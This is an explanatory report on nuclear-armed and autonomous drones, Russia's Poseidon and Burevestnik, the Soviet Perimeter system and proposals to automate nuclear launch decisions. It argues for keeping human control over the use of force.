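# Drones with nuclear or chemical payloads and armed drone swarms: escalation risks and the case for human control

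## Payloads, autonomy and the decisions that can be handed to machines

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle that operates in the air, on land or at sea. A person may pilot it remotely, or software may steer it. Armed drones have become ordinary weapons of war. Drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to UN figures cited in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

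Armed drones usually carry conventional explosives, but they can also carry weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons, or others of comparable destructive effect. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Ukraine has accused Russian troops of dropping irritant gas from small hobbyist-type drones. Militaries are also working on swarms, groups of drones that coordinate towards a shared aim, and some analysts want to class armed swarms as WMD themselves. These weapons raise questions about how wars start and spread, and about how much of the decision to kill people can safely or rightly be left to a machine.

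A weapon's payload, whether it has a crew, and which decisions a machine makes can vary independently, though arguments about these weapons often conflate them. A ballistic missile has no crew and may carry a nuclear warhead, but people choose its target before launch and nothing on board picks another. The Israeli Harpy drone carries conventional explosive, but since the early 1990s it has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself. Having a crew aboard doesn't guarantee that a person picks the target either. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, since replaced, let human-supervised systems select and engage targets other than people to defend crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

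It can also be impossible to tell from the outside what payload a weapon carries. Klare (2023) notes in *Assessing the Dangers* that China's DF-17 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An officer who correctly identifies one in flight therefore still does not know which warhead it has.

### Three decisions

A government's use of a weapon involves up to three decisions. First, political leaders decide to use force, against whom and with what kind of weapon. In a long war they rarely make this decision, but commanders apply it thousands of times. Second, someone decides to release a weapon, as when a pilot drops a bomb or a soldier launches a drone. Third, there may still be a choice of target after release if the weapon has sensors and can steer. For most of military history this last choice did not exist, because a shell went where its crew had aimed it.

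| Weapon | Political decision to use force | Release | Choice of target after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber | Political leaders | Aircrew, on orders | None left: the crew aimed before dropping the bomb |
| Cruise missile | Political leaders | Launch crew, on orders | None left: planners set the target and the missile navigates to it |
| Remotely piloted drone | Political leaders | Remote operator | Remote operator, while the link to the weapon holds |
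| Autonomous weapon | Political leaders | The commander or operator who activates it | Machine, within limits that people set beforehand |
| Automated launch system | Political leaders, in advance, when they switch the system on | Machine, when its sensors register the preset conditions | Usually none left: planners set the missiles' targets beforehand |

Autonomous weapons and automated launch systems are easily confused, but they hand different decisions to machines. A person still decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and the machine then selects the target. An automated launch system takes over the decision to fire, though it could use ordinary missiles against targets that staff officers chose years earlier. It also weakens the political decision, because leaders make it before the crisis, without knowing the facts. The table shows a fully automated launch system. The nearest real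 example is Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for semi-automated nuclear retaliation. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) reports a wide belief that a person must still authorise its launch.

A cruise missile can fly hundreds of kilometres unaided, around hills and past defences, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose its target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, explains that the US classifies these weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target that a human has identified, count as semi-autonomous.

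An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. This is close to the Pentagon's 2023 definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) prints in full. The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) used similar terms in its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that no agreed international definition existed. The expert group has since adopted a final report that includes a characterization, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)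 records. That characterization may not reflect full agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

The definition of an autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. Some autonomous weapons don't use it, as the Turkish news outlet Anews noted in a November 2026 explainer. For many drones, a remote pilot makes every decision about targets.

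When a weapon selects its own target, the person releasing it chooses an area, a period and a kind of target rather than a specific one, and is responsible for whatever it strikes within those limits. According to Anews, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. American policy accepts this. A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) describes the required human judgment as assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

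### Where a person's choice of target ends

The scheme is weak on how specifically a person must select a target for the selection to count. The Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives a hypothetical case. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, Just Security considers the chain of human judgment arguably broken, and finds it unclear whether the officer who approved the original target would be held responsible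 for an unlawful strike.

In a United Nations transcript of the expert group's talks, the chair explains that a system still fits the group's characterization of an autonomous weapon if people set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. An order to hit "any armoured vehicle" therefore leaves the choice of target to the machine. The scattered tanks are harder to classify because they fall somewhere between that order and a named target, and weapons that search for targets will keep producing similar cases.

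### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate instead describes human control in terms of a "loop". A human is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can only stop an attack, and out of the loop if they can do neither. An autonomous weapon can have a human on the loop or out of it, but not in it. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of autonomous weapons explicitly includes those that operators can override, provided the weapons can select and engage targets without further input.

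The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, is an example of a weapon with a human in the loop, though its hardware may reveal little about that control. Just Security describes it as able to carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. The drone could be an autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one. A change of orders or settings might move it to another row of the table without changing how it looks to an adversary or an inspector.

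Many drones in Ukraine are a less obvious example of this. Mother Jones reports that AI takes control of them for the last 500 metres of the approach. If the pilot picked the target before the handover, a human was in the loop, much as with a fire-and-forget missile, but the pilot may lose the chance to change his mind in those last seconds.

The clearest example of a human on the loop is the defence of a base against a salvo of incoming missiles, which the 2012 American directive allowed. The system engages each missile while an operator watches and can halt it. That arrangement may spread well beyond self-defence. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them today. A Pentagon official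 told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open whether one is in the loop for other decisions. The formal categories may also change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year, as Mondaq reports.

Cases with a human out of the loop are harder to establish because nobody was watching what the software did. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. He has a product to sell, so his claim deserves some caution, but his account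 closely fits the table's row for an autonomous weapon. In it, people chose the area and time of the attack, and the drones selected which people to target.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The wreck contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had flown fully autonomously. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could have stopped the drone in flight, but weaker evidence that software chose the victims, because a drone flying to coordinates set before launch doesn't need an antenna either. There is a similar, older dispute over Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya. A 2021 UN report led some analysts to call them fully autonomous, but the manufacturer rejects that description.

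The term "human in the loop" is clearer when it specifies which decision the person makes. A person may approve a weapon's release but have no say over its target, so a critic and a defence ministry can truthfully describe the same arrangement in opposite terms. Many campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control, a stricter standard under which the person must also understand the weapon and its setting and have the time and means to decide.

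Swarms are hard to place in these categories because one person may be supervising many machines at once. Drones form a swarm when they coordinate with each other, whatever their number. Anduril promotes the Altius as working this way, with teams of drones that recognise and track targets and divide the hunt among themselves under a single human operator. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, sent many drones at once, but by Ukraine's account each had its own pilot, so it was a mass attack rather than a swarm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones near Bakhmut a swarm, which is accurate if they shared information or divided up the field between them, but not if they searched the same ground independently.

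### Terms from nuclear strategy

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a state receives warning of nuclear use, orders it and carries it out. The American version has more than 200 systems, according to Hruby and Miller. For early warning, a satellite detects the heat of a possible missile launch and triggers an alert at a command post in Colorado, where analysts check the detection against ground radar and validate the calculated path. If they believe the threat is real, they pass the alert at once to military and political leaders; otherwise, they stop it there. Machines already do much of the detecting and calculating, so even when a human decides on launch, that decision can depend almost wholly on machine output.

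Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an enemy that destroyed all of a country's airfields and silos would still face the missiles on submarines hidden at sea.

When both sides have that ability and trust it, neither gains much by striking first in a crisis. Strategists call this crisis stability. Weapons can weaken it even if nobody fires them. From 1986 the United States kept Peacekeeper missiles, each able to carry ten warheads, in fixed silos whose locations the Soviet Union knew. One or two Soviet warheads could in principle destroy ten American ones, so the missiles were a tempting target, and the United States had a reason to launch them early in a crisis, before losing them.

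Inadvertent escalation occurs when deliberate acts raise the level of conflict in a way nobody intended. Klare's example involves the practice of running nuclear and conventional forces over the same warning and communications links, which the physicist James Acton calls "entanglement". In a conventional war, one side uses a cyberattack to disable the other's command links, intending only to hamper its army and air force. The other side sees its nuclear links failing, fears that a nuclear strike is on the way, and launches its nuclear weapons before it can lose them. Better engineering alone would not remove this danger, because every system in the example worked as designed.

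### What the treaties govern

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, however they are delivered. It also forbids the use of riot control agents such as CS tear gas as a method of warfare. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts or bans conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN expert group has been discussing autonomous weapons under this treaty.

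The payload determines which of these treaties applies, whether or not anyone is aboard. This leaves a gap in which any of the five recognised nuclear powers can put a nuclear warhead on a drone without breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and new rules on autonomy under a convention for conventional arms might not cover that drone either.

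## Uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons

Russia has gone further than any other state towards putting a nuclear warhead on a drone. Its Poseidon is an underwater vehicle about 24 metres long, powered by a small nuclear reactor. A submarine would release it at sea, and it would then cross an ocean to strike a coast. The idea dates from the Cold War. Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a brief for the Hertie School in Berlin, mentions the T-15, a nuclear torpedo that the Soviet Union meant to use against American naval bases but never deployed.

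President Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon in March 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, which he said would eventually strip Russia's nuclear forces of their value. Those defences target warheads in space or in the air, so a weapon that travels under water avoids them. Four months later the Russian defence ministry added a second purpose, attacking aircraft carrier groups, which some analysts doubt. To follow a moving ship, Poseidon would have to stay in contact with its commanders or track the ship with its own sonar, and Lemmer notes that either is hard to do without risking detection.

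### The submarines and the 2025 test

Two submarines can carry Poseidon so far. Builders began the 184-metre Belgorod in 1992 as a cruise-missile submarine and later modified it for special missions, including spying. It joined the navy in July 2022 and has taken Poseidon into Arctic waters for testing. Khabarovsk is the first of a class designed for Poseidon from the start. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes it as a shortened version of the Borei class, Russia's newest ballistic missile submarines, without the missile section. Work on Khabarovsk began in 2014 and the navy expected it in 2020, but it did not leave the construction hall until 1 November 2025.

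Russian military blogs reported that Khabarovsk put to sea from Severodvinsk on 17 August 2026 for trials in the White Sea. Neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had confirmed the voyage when Nilsen wrote the next day. The submarine must still pass its trials before the navy accepts it, according to El Cronista. It will then go to the Pacific Fleet, which is still building a facility for Poseidon. Work on a second boat, Orenburg, began in 2025, and it is unclear whether work on the third has started.

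Russia planned 30 vehicles, enough to fill five submarines with six each. Richard Connolly of the Royal United Services Institute, a British military think tank, told the Telegraph that they are "boutique" torpedoes that Russia does not build in large numbers, according to Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν*.

On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had successfully tested Poseidon the day before, though *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) dates the test to the 29th. Putin said that a submarine launched the vehicle on its booster engine, and that for the first time the reactor then started and ran "for a certain period of time". A reactor run of unspecified length does not show that Poseidon can achieve its advertised range, which would take it across an ocean.

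Putin's statements since then have been inconsistent. In November 2025 he announced that Poseidon was ready for deployment, Cole reports. In May 2026 he said that work on it was in its final stage, according to *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, by the state news agency TASS. On 26 July he told sailors that Russia was still moving towards finishing the work and putting Poseidon on combat duty, according to Петров's (2026) report for Russian state media, *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*. The later statements are more believable, because a government rarely gains by calling its own weapon unfinished. Cole's survey of 25 November 2026 lists no test after October 2025 and no deployment.

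### What outsiders can confirm

The Poseidon programme is real, though its performance is less certain. Lemmer considers the test infrastructure the best evidence that the programme exists, because Poseidon is too big for ordinary submarines and Russia has had to build or modify vessels to carry it. US intelligence had counted at least 11 trials by the time of the brief.

| Feature | What Russian officials or media claim | What outside analysts make of it |
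|---|---|---|
| Range | About 10,000 km | Practically unlimited in theory, because of the reactor; no publicly confirmed ocean crossing |
| Speed | Up to 100 knots (185 km/h) | Probably about 70 knots, and less if it tries to stay quiet |
| Depth | About 1,000 m | Plausible for a vehicle with no crew, but not independently verified |
| Warhead | From 2 megatons to 100 or even 200 | Most experts favour 2 megatons but don't rule out more |
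| Autonomy | Described as an autonomous vehicle | Unknown |

Putin has also said that Poseidon's power far exceeds that of Sarmat, Russia's new heavy intercontinental missile. Sarmat can carry many warheads, so either Poseidon's warhead is much larger than two megatons or he was speaking loosely. Claims that Poseidon could flood a coast with a tsunami look even weaker. A 1996 report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency found that only about 5 percent of the energy of a shallow underwater explosion goes into waves. Heavy local fallout is a more credible danger, and Lemmer expects a Poseidon explosion to produce it.

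The last row of the table matters most for human control. Poseidon is an autonomous weapon if it searches for a carrier group and selects the ship to attack, but not if it steers to a city that planners chose before launch, as a cruise missile would. Lemmer leaves open whether Poseidon is a very large torpedo or a vehicle that could roam the oceans for months awaiting an order, and Russia's public statements have not settled the question.

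### Burevestnik and Haeil

Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall, is a cruise missile with the same kind of propulsion. A small reactor would let it fly low for thousands of kilometres around radars and missile defences. Cole cites the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, which counted at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes. Russia then claimed that the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Its average speed would have been roughly 930 km/h, which is ordinary for a cruise missile.

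This claim is better supported than Russia's claims about Poseidon. *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that Norway's military intelligence observed the test from a distance and later confirmed the flight, though it's less clear that anyone outside Russia has verified the full distance. In August 2026 monitoring aircraft and ships gathered again around Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia launches the missile, but one open-source observer cautioned that this could be a rehearsal. Cole lists no successful flight after the one in 2025, and in May 2026 Putin described Burevestnik, like Poseidon, as in its final stage.

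North Korea's Haeil, whose name means "tsunami", is a smaller underwater drone with no known reactor. Its likely targets are ports and fleets in the region. State media said in March 2023 that one had run under water for more than 59 hours before detonating a test warhead, and claimed a test of a newer version in January 2024. South Korea's military judged that the 2023 claims were probably exaggerated or fabricated. North Korea has displayed large torpedo-shaped vehicles in public, but this isn't proof that it has a working nuclear warhead that fits inside one, or the navigation to deliver it.

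### From launch to arrival

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes 30 to 40 minutes to travel from Russia to the United States, while Poseidon would take days. It would cover 10,000 kilometres in about 54 hours at 100 knots, the speed Russia claims, in a little over three days at 70 knots, and in nine days at 25 knots, about the speed of an American attack submarine.

No nuclear-armed state is known to be able to recall a ballistic missile after launch, but the missile's flight lasts only half an hour, and little can change in that time. Poseidon would be beyond recall for three to nine days. In that time, a government could fall, a ceasefire could take hold, or the warning that prompted the launch could turn out to be false. A crewed bomber takes hours to reach its target, but its commanders can recall it by radio.

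Radio barely penetrates seawater. Very low frequencies reach a few tens of metres down, so submarines come near the surface or trail an antenna to receive orders. Extremely low frequencies go deeper but carry only a few characters a minute, and Poseidon could not use them to reply. At 1,000 metres, a radio signal would be unlikely to reach it. Sound travels much further through water, but anyone with a hydrophone can hear it. Poseidon could rise at set times to listen for orders, but this would make it slower and easier to find.

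Even if the link works, Russia's engineers have to decide in advance what the vehicle should do if no message comes. If it continues to its target, an American cyberattack on Russian transmitters, or just bad reception, could block an order to cancel the strike, and the strike would go ahead. If it stops, an enemy could disable it by destroying the transmitters, and Poseidon could not retaliate after Russia's leadership had been killed. Its second-strike role therefore favours letting it continue, the more dangerous option. That would resemble Perimeter, the semi-automated Soviet retaliation system, except that a person would have ordered Poseidon's launch. Most international pledges on human control of nuclear weapons, including those in UN resolutions, concern the launch order and would do little to ensure human control in the days after it.

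Warheads on uncrewed vehicles are also harder to keep secure. A ballistic missile stays under guard in a silo or submarine until launch, and afterwards nobody has time to seize it. A Poseidon whose reactor failed halfway would leave a warhead and a radioactive reactor on the seabed, possibly closer to the enemy's coast than to Russia's. The United States has gone to great lengths to recover such things. It spent weeks in 1966 retrieving a hydrogen bomb from the sea off Palomares in Spain, and in 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet missile submarine from the floor of the Pacific. A captured warhead would provide valuable intelligence even if built-in locks kept anyone from detonating it.

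Recovering one's own weapon can also be dangerous, even in peacetime. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval range on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two service members and briefly raised radiation levels nearby, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. Russia never named the weapon, but American officials said it was a Burevestnik that had lain on the seabed since an earlier failed test and exploded while a crew was recovering it.

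### Patrol or attack

Satellite and radar warnings of a ballistic missile can be false, but a real launch is unmistakable. Poseidon gives no such signal. If the US Navy detected one in mid-Atlantic, it could be on a test run without a warhead, on a patrol that Moscow meant to end quietly, or two days from striking New York. Lemmer also raises the possibility of conventional and unarmed versions, which would be hard to tell from the nuclear version by sonar.

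The long transit would give Washington time to demand that Moscow turn the vehicle back, but Moscow might be unable to reach it, or to prove that it had. Washington would have to choose between trusting an assurance that nobody could check and destroying a Russian nuclear weapon in international waters based on a guess.

William Alberque, a former NATO official, thinks Russia could exploit that uncertainty. In remarks that Newsit relays, he imagines Russia releasing Poseidons early in a crisis and announcing that they will strike American submarine bases if the United States intervenes. The strike can be conditional only if Poseidon can wait for orders or take new ones after its release, and nobody has confirmed that it can. If it can't be recalled, it will attack the bases whether or not the United States intervenes, so the United States has nothing to gain by staying out. Russia could bluff,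 and American leaders would have to decide whether to believe it while the vehicles were under way.

### Safer retaliation or another way to have an accident

The argument that Poseidon is a stabilising weapon rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says that states that lose confidence in this capability may diversify their nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Launch on warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide. If Poseidon convinced Russia that it could wait and still retaliate, both sides would be safer.

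Poseidon can deter an attack even though it is slow, because an attacker who expects to lose his coastal cities next week has nearly as much reason to hold back as one who expects to lose them within the hour. Analysts sometimes call it a "third-strike" weapon, however, because the war might be over before it arrived, and Lemmer concludes that it offers revenge but little strategic value. Poseidon is also poorly suited to a surprise attack on missile silos, because it is slow and couldn't reach them. Joshua Portzer, a US Navy officer, has argued that a surprise strike on Norfolk or San Diego could cripple the American fleet, but the missile submarines already at sea would survive to retaliate.

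Russia already has the capability that Poseidon would provide. El Español's *Rusia prueba un misil nuclear Bulavá desde un submarino* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the submarine Generalissimus Suvorov fired a Bulava ballistic missile from the Sea of Okhotsk to a range in the Arkhangelsk region. Submarines of its class hold up to 16 such missiles, each able to carry as many as six warheads by some estimates, so one boat could deliver up to 96 warheads, compared with six for Khabarovsk. It could also reach targets far inland. James Mattis, then US defence secretary, said in 2018 that Poseidon would not change the strategic balance because Russia could already hit American cities.

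Russia's defenders would reply that Poseidon protects the country against future improvements in American missile defences. The Golden Dome project, which President Trump announced in 2025 to shield the whole United States, makes that worry more plausible, and Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields showed that bombers on the ground are also exposed. But a shield able to stop most of Russia's missiles remains a distant prospect, and the military analyst Michael Kofman has written that improving existing missiles would have been "infinitely cheaper". There is also no sign that Poseidon has persuaded Russia to wait longer before firing. Su and colleagues note that outside analysts still describe Russia's posture as launching on warning or under attack.

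Poseidon may add pressure to act early. An enemy can track and sink the submarine that carries it before any vehicle is released, and for now there are only two such submarines, one of them unfinished. In a crisis, Russian commanders would have reason to release the vehicles before losing the submarines. That would put nuclear weapons in the water, possibly beyond recall, when leaders most need to be able to change their minds. A seabed version, which analysts call Skif, would not depend on a submarine but would leave a warhead and a reactor unattended.

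The accident risk exists even in peacetime. Poseidon's reactor probably has little shielding, for lack of room, and the head of Norwegian intelligence said in 2021 that radiological accidents had already occurred. Burevestnik may leave a radioactive trail as it flies. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War and gave them up as too hazardous. The seven known deaths came from the Burevestnik programme, and Poseidon's safety record is largely secret, so nobody can quantify the danger. But Russia takes a risk every time it sends a reactor to sea, while the deterrent benefit depends on an effective American missile defence, which does not yet exist. On present evidence, these weapons add more danger than deterrence, though such a defence would change that judgment.

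### New START and its expiry

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. The reactor-powered Poseidon and Burevestnik are none of these, though both could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Russia accepted that the treaty covered Sarmat, and it showed American inspectors the Avangard glide vehicle, which rides on a ballistic missile. But it held that the treaty did not cover Poseidon or Burevestnik.

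The treaty allowed either party to raise the question of a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission, but the other had no duty to accept limits on it. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the commission had not met for years when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The expiry of New START lifted no restriction on Poseidon, but it did remove one of the weapon's advantages. While the treaty's limits held, Russia could deploy Poseidons in addition to the 1,550 warheads it was allowed. Now it can add warheads more cheaply by loading more of them onto missiles it already has, provided it is willing to see the United States do the same. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if Washington did too, but those limits would still not have covered Poseidon.

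A successor to New START could cover Poseidon by counting all vehicles of intercontinental range, regardless of their path. Poseidon might be easier to verify than most new weapons because it needs specially built or modified submarines, which satellites can watch in port. Burevestnik, which launches from land, would be harder to verify. The 1971 Seabed Treaty, to which Russia and the United States both belong, already forbids placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Leaving a Skif on the floor of the open Atlantic would therefore violate the treaty, though sending a Poseidon through the water above would not.

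## Automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons

A person would still order the launch of a Poseidon, even if nobody could recall it afterwards, but a government could also automate the order itself. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, and two American analysts have since argued that the United States needs an equivalent. Automation could ensure retaliation after an attack had killed a country's leaders. It could also help a government coerce others by making them believe a threat that no sane leader would carry out.

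### How Perimeter works

Perimeter entered service in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who worked on it, and from the journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson. Their accounts, and the summary that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give, suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Senior leaders who fear an attack switch the system on. Hoffman calls this the "permission sanction" in a passage that Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes. Duty officers go to deep concrete bunkers.
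2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors register one, the system checks for a working communications link to the leadership. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which relays Thompson's reporting, the system shuts down if the link works and between 15 minutes and an hour pass without further signs of attack. Someone is then presumably alive to give orders.
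4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The officer can then launch command rockets, which carry transmitters. In flight they broadcast the launch order to the nuclear missiles still in their silos.

Sensors and software therefore determine whether the officer receives launch authority, and the officer decides whether to use it. The officer's decision is a safeguard, but perhaps a weak one. Thompson (2009) describes a soldier alone underground, trained to follow checklists, who sees every sign that the enemy has just destroyed his country. Thompson asked Yarynich whether any officer in that position would simply launch. "I cannot say if I would push the button," Yarynich replied. The officer would have no superior to consult and little new information, because the system hands over authority only when communications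 have failed.

Perimeter may still be running. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described it as improved and functioning, though Warrior Maven says it is unclear what he meant by either word. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Thompson said the system was in place but on lower alert.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which seems to defeat its purpose, since a deterrent cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Part of Thompson's explanation, which The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes, is that the Soviets "also built the system to deter themselves". For that purpose, only Soviet leaders had to know about it. A leader who receives an uncertain warning of incoming missiles has a reason to fire before they land. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether the warning was true,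 knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died.

### The argument for an American version

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that American leaders are running out of time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. The paper cites an estimate by an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Low-flying cruise missiles that are hard to detect on radar could leave even less time. An enemy that thought it could destroy the command system before the president reacted might be tempted to try.

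Their list of threats also includes the much slower Poseidon. It could surprise its target only by going undetected, and faster software doesn't help against a weapon that the sensors have missed.

Lowther and McGiffin consider four ways to address the problem. The United States could build forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could place its own fast weapons near its adversaries, to put them under the same pressure and get them to agree to arms control. Or it could build a command system based on artificial intelligence (AI). The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect the attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI's failures are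 "numerous" and that it could not learn from a series of past nuclear wars the way a machine learned the board game Go from past games. They also say that getting Washington to face the problem matters more to them than which option it chooses.

Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, made the proposal more specific. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of his preferred response. In automatic mode, it would match an incoming strike to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary he had done so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before any assessment went forward, and a human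 would step in if they disagreed.

The manual mode has considerable merit. According to the same article, presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises, yet a president might have less than ten minutes to understand a warning and choose a response that could kill millions. Rehearsing the decision would probably improve it, and a president could do that without any AI.

The automatic mode drew the criticism. In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) summed up the original idea as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin reply that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president has already chosen the responses. But he has chosen only how to respond to an attack. In automatic mode, the software determines whether an attack has begun, which is the harder judgment in a nuclear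 crisis. Perimeter is a more cautious design because it acts only after nuclear explosions and then leaves the decision to an officer. Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to weapons still in flight, with no officer involved. Their description of Perimeter omits the officer.

Other analysts find the 2019 proposal too vague. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom the follow-up quotes, want a debate about the technical merits of particular uses of AI, and think a call for an "automated strategic response system" is too imprecise to support one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many benefits for AI in nuclear deterrence but insist that accountable humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Nearly all scholars in the field agree with this requirement, including those who are relatively optimistic about automation.

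An automated launch system could also be hacked, even if it were disconnected from the internet. The United States and Israel used their Stuxnet malware to damage Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which was disconnected. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Automation would give an intruder more to gain, since a false input might be enough to start a war, or a blocked input enough to prevent retaliation.

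The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes the "always/never" dilemma, in which nuclear weapons must always work when leaders order their use and never go off otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. Weapons that fire automatically are more likely to fire by mistake, while weapons behind many safeguards are easier to destroy or disable in a crisis.

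Lowther and McGiffin's own first option addresses most of their worry at a lower risk. American missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so they do not have to fire within six minutes. The remaining danger is that nobody is alive to give the order. A government can deal with that by delegating launch authority to people, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. An officer with that authority might launch without good reason, but he can at least doubt the warning on his screen.

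### What people did in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within minutes, officers had checked the data from the satellites and radars and found no missiles. Someone had fed an exercise simulating an attack into the live warning system.

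A rule to launch when the screens showed a massive attack would have started a nuclear war that morning. A better rule would have checked the sensors directly, but its designers would have had to foresee a fault between the sensors and the screens. The officers could investigate a warning that seemed odd without having foreseen its cause.

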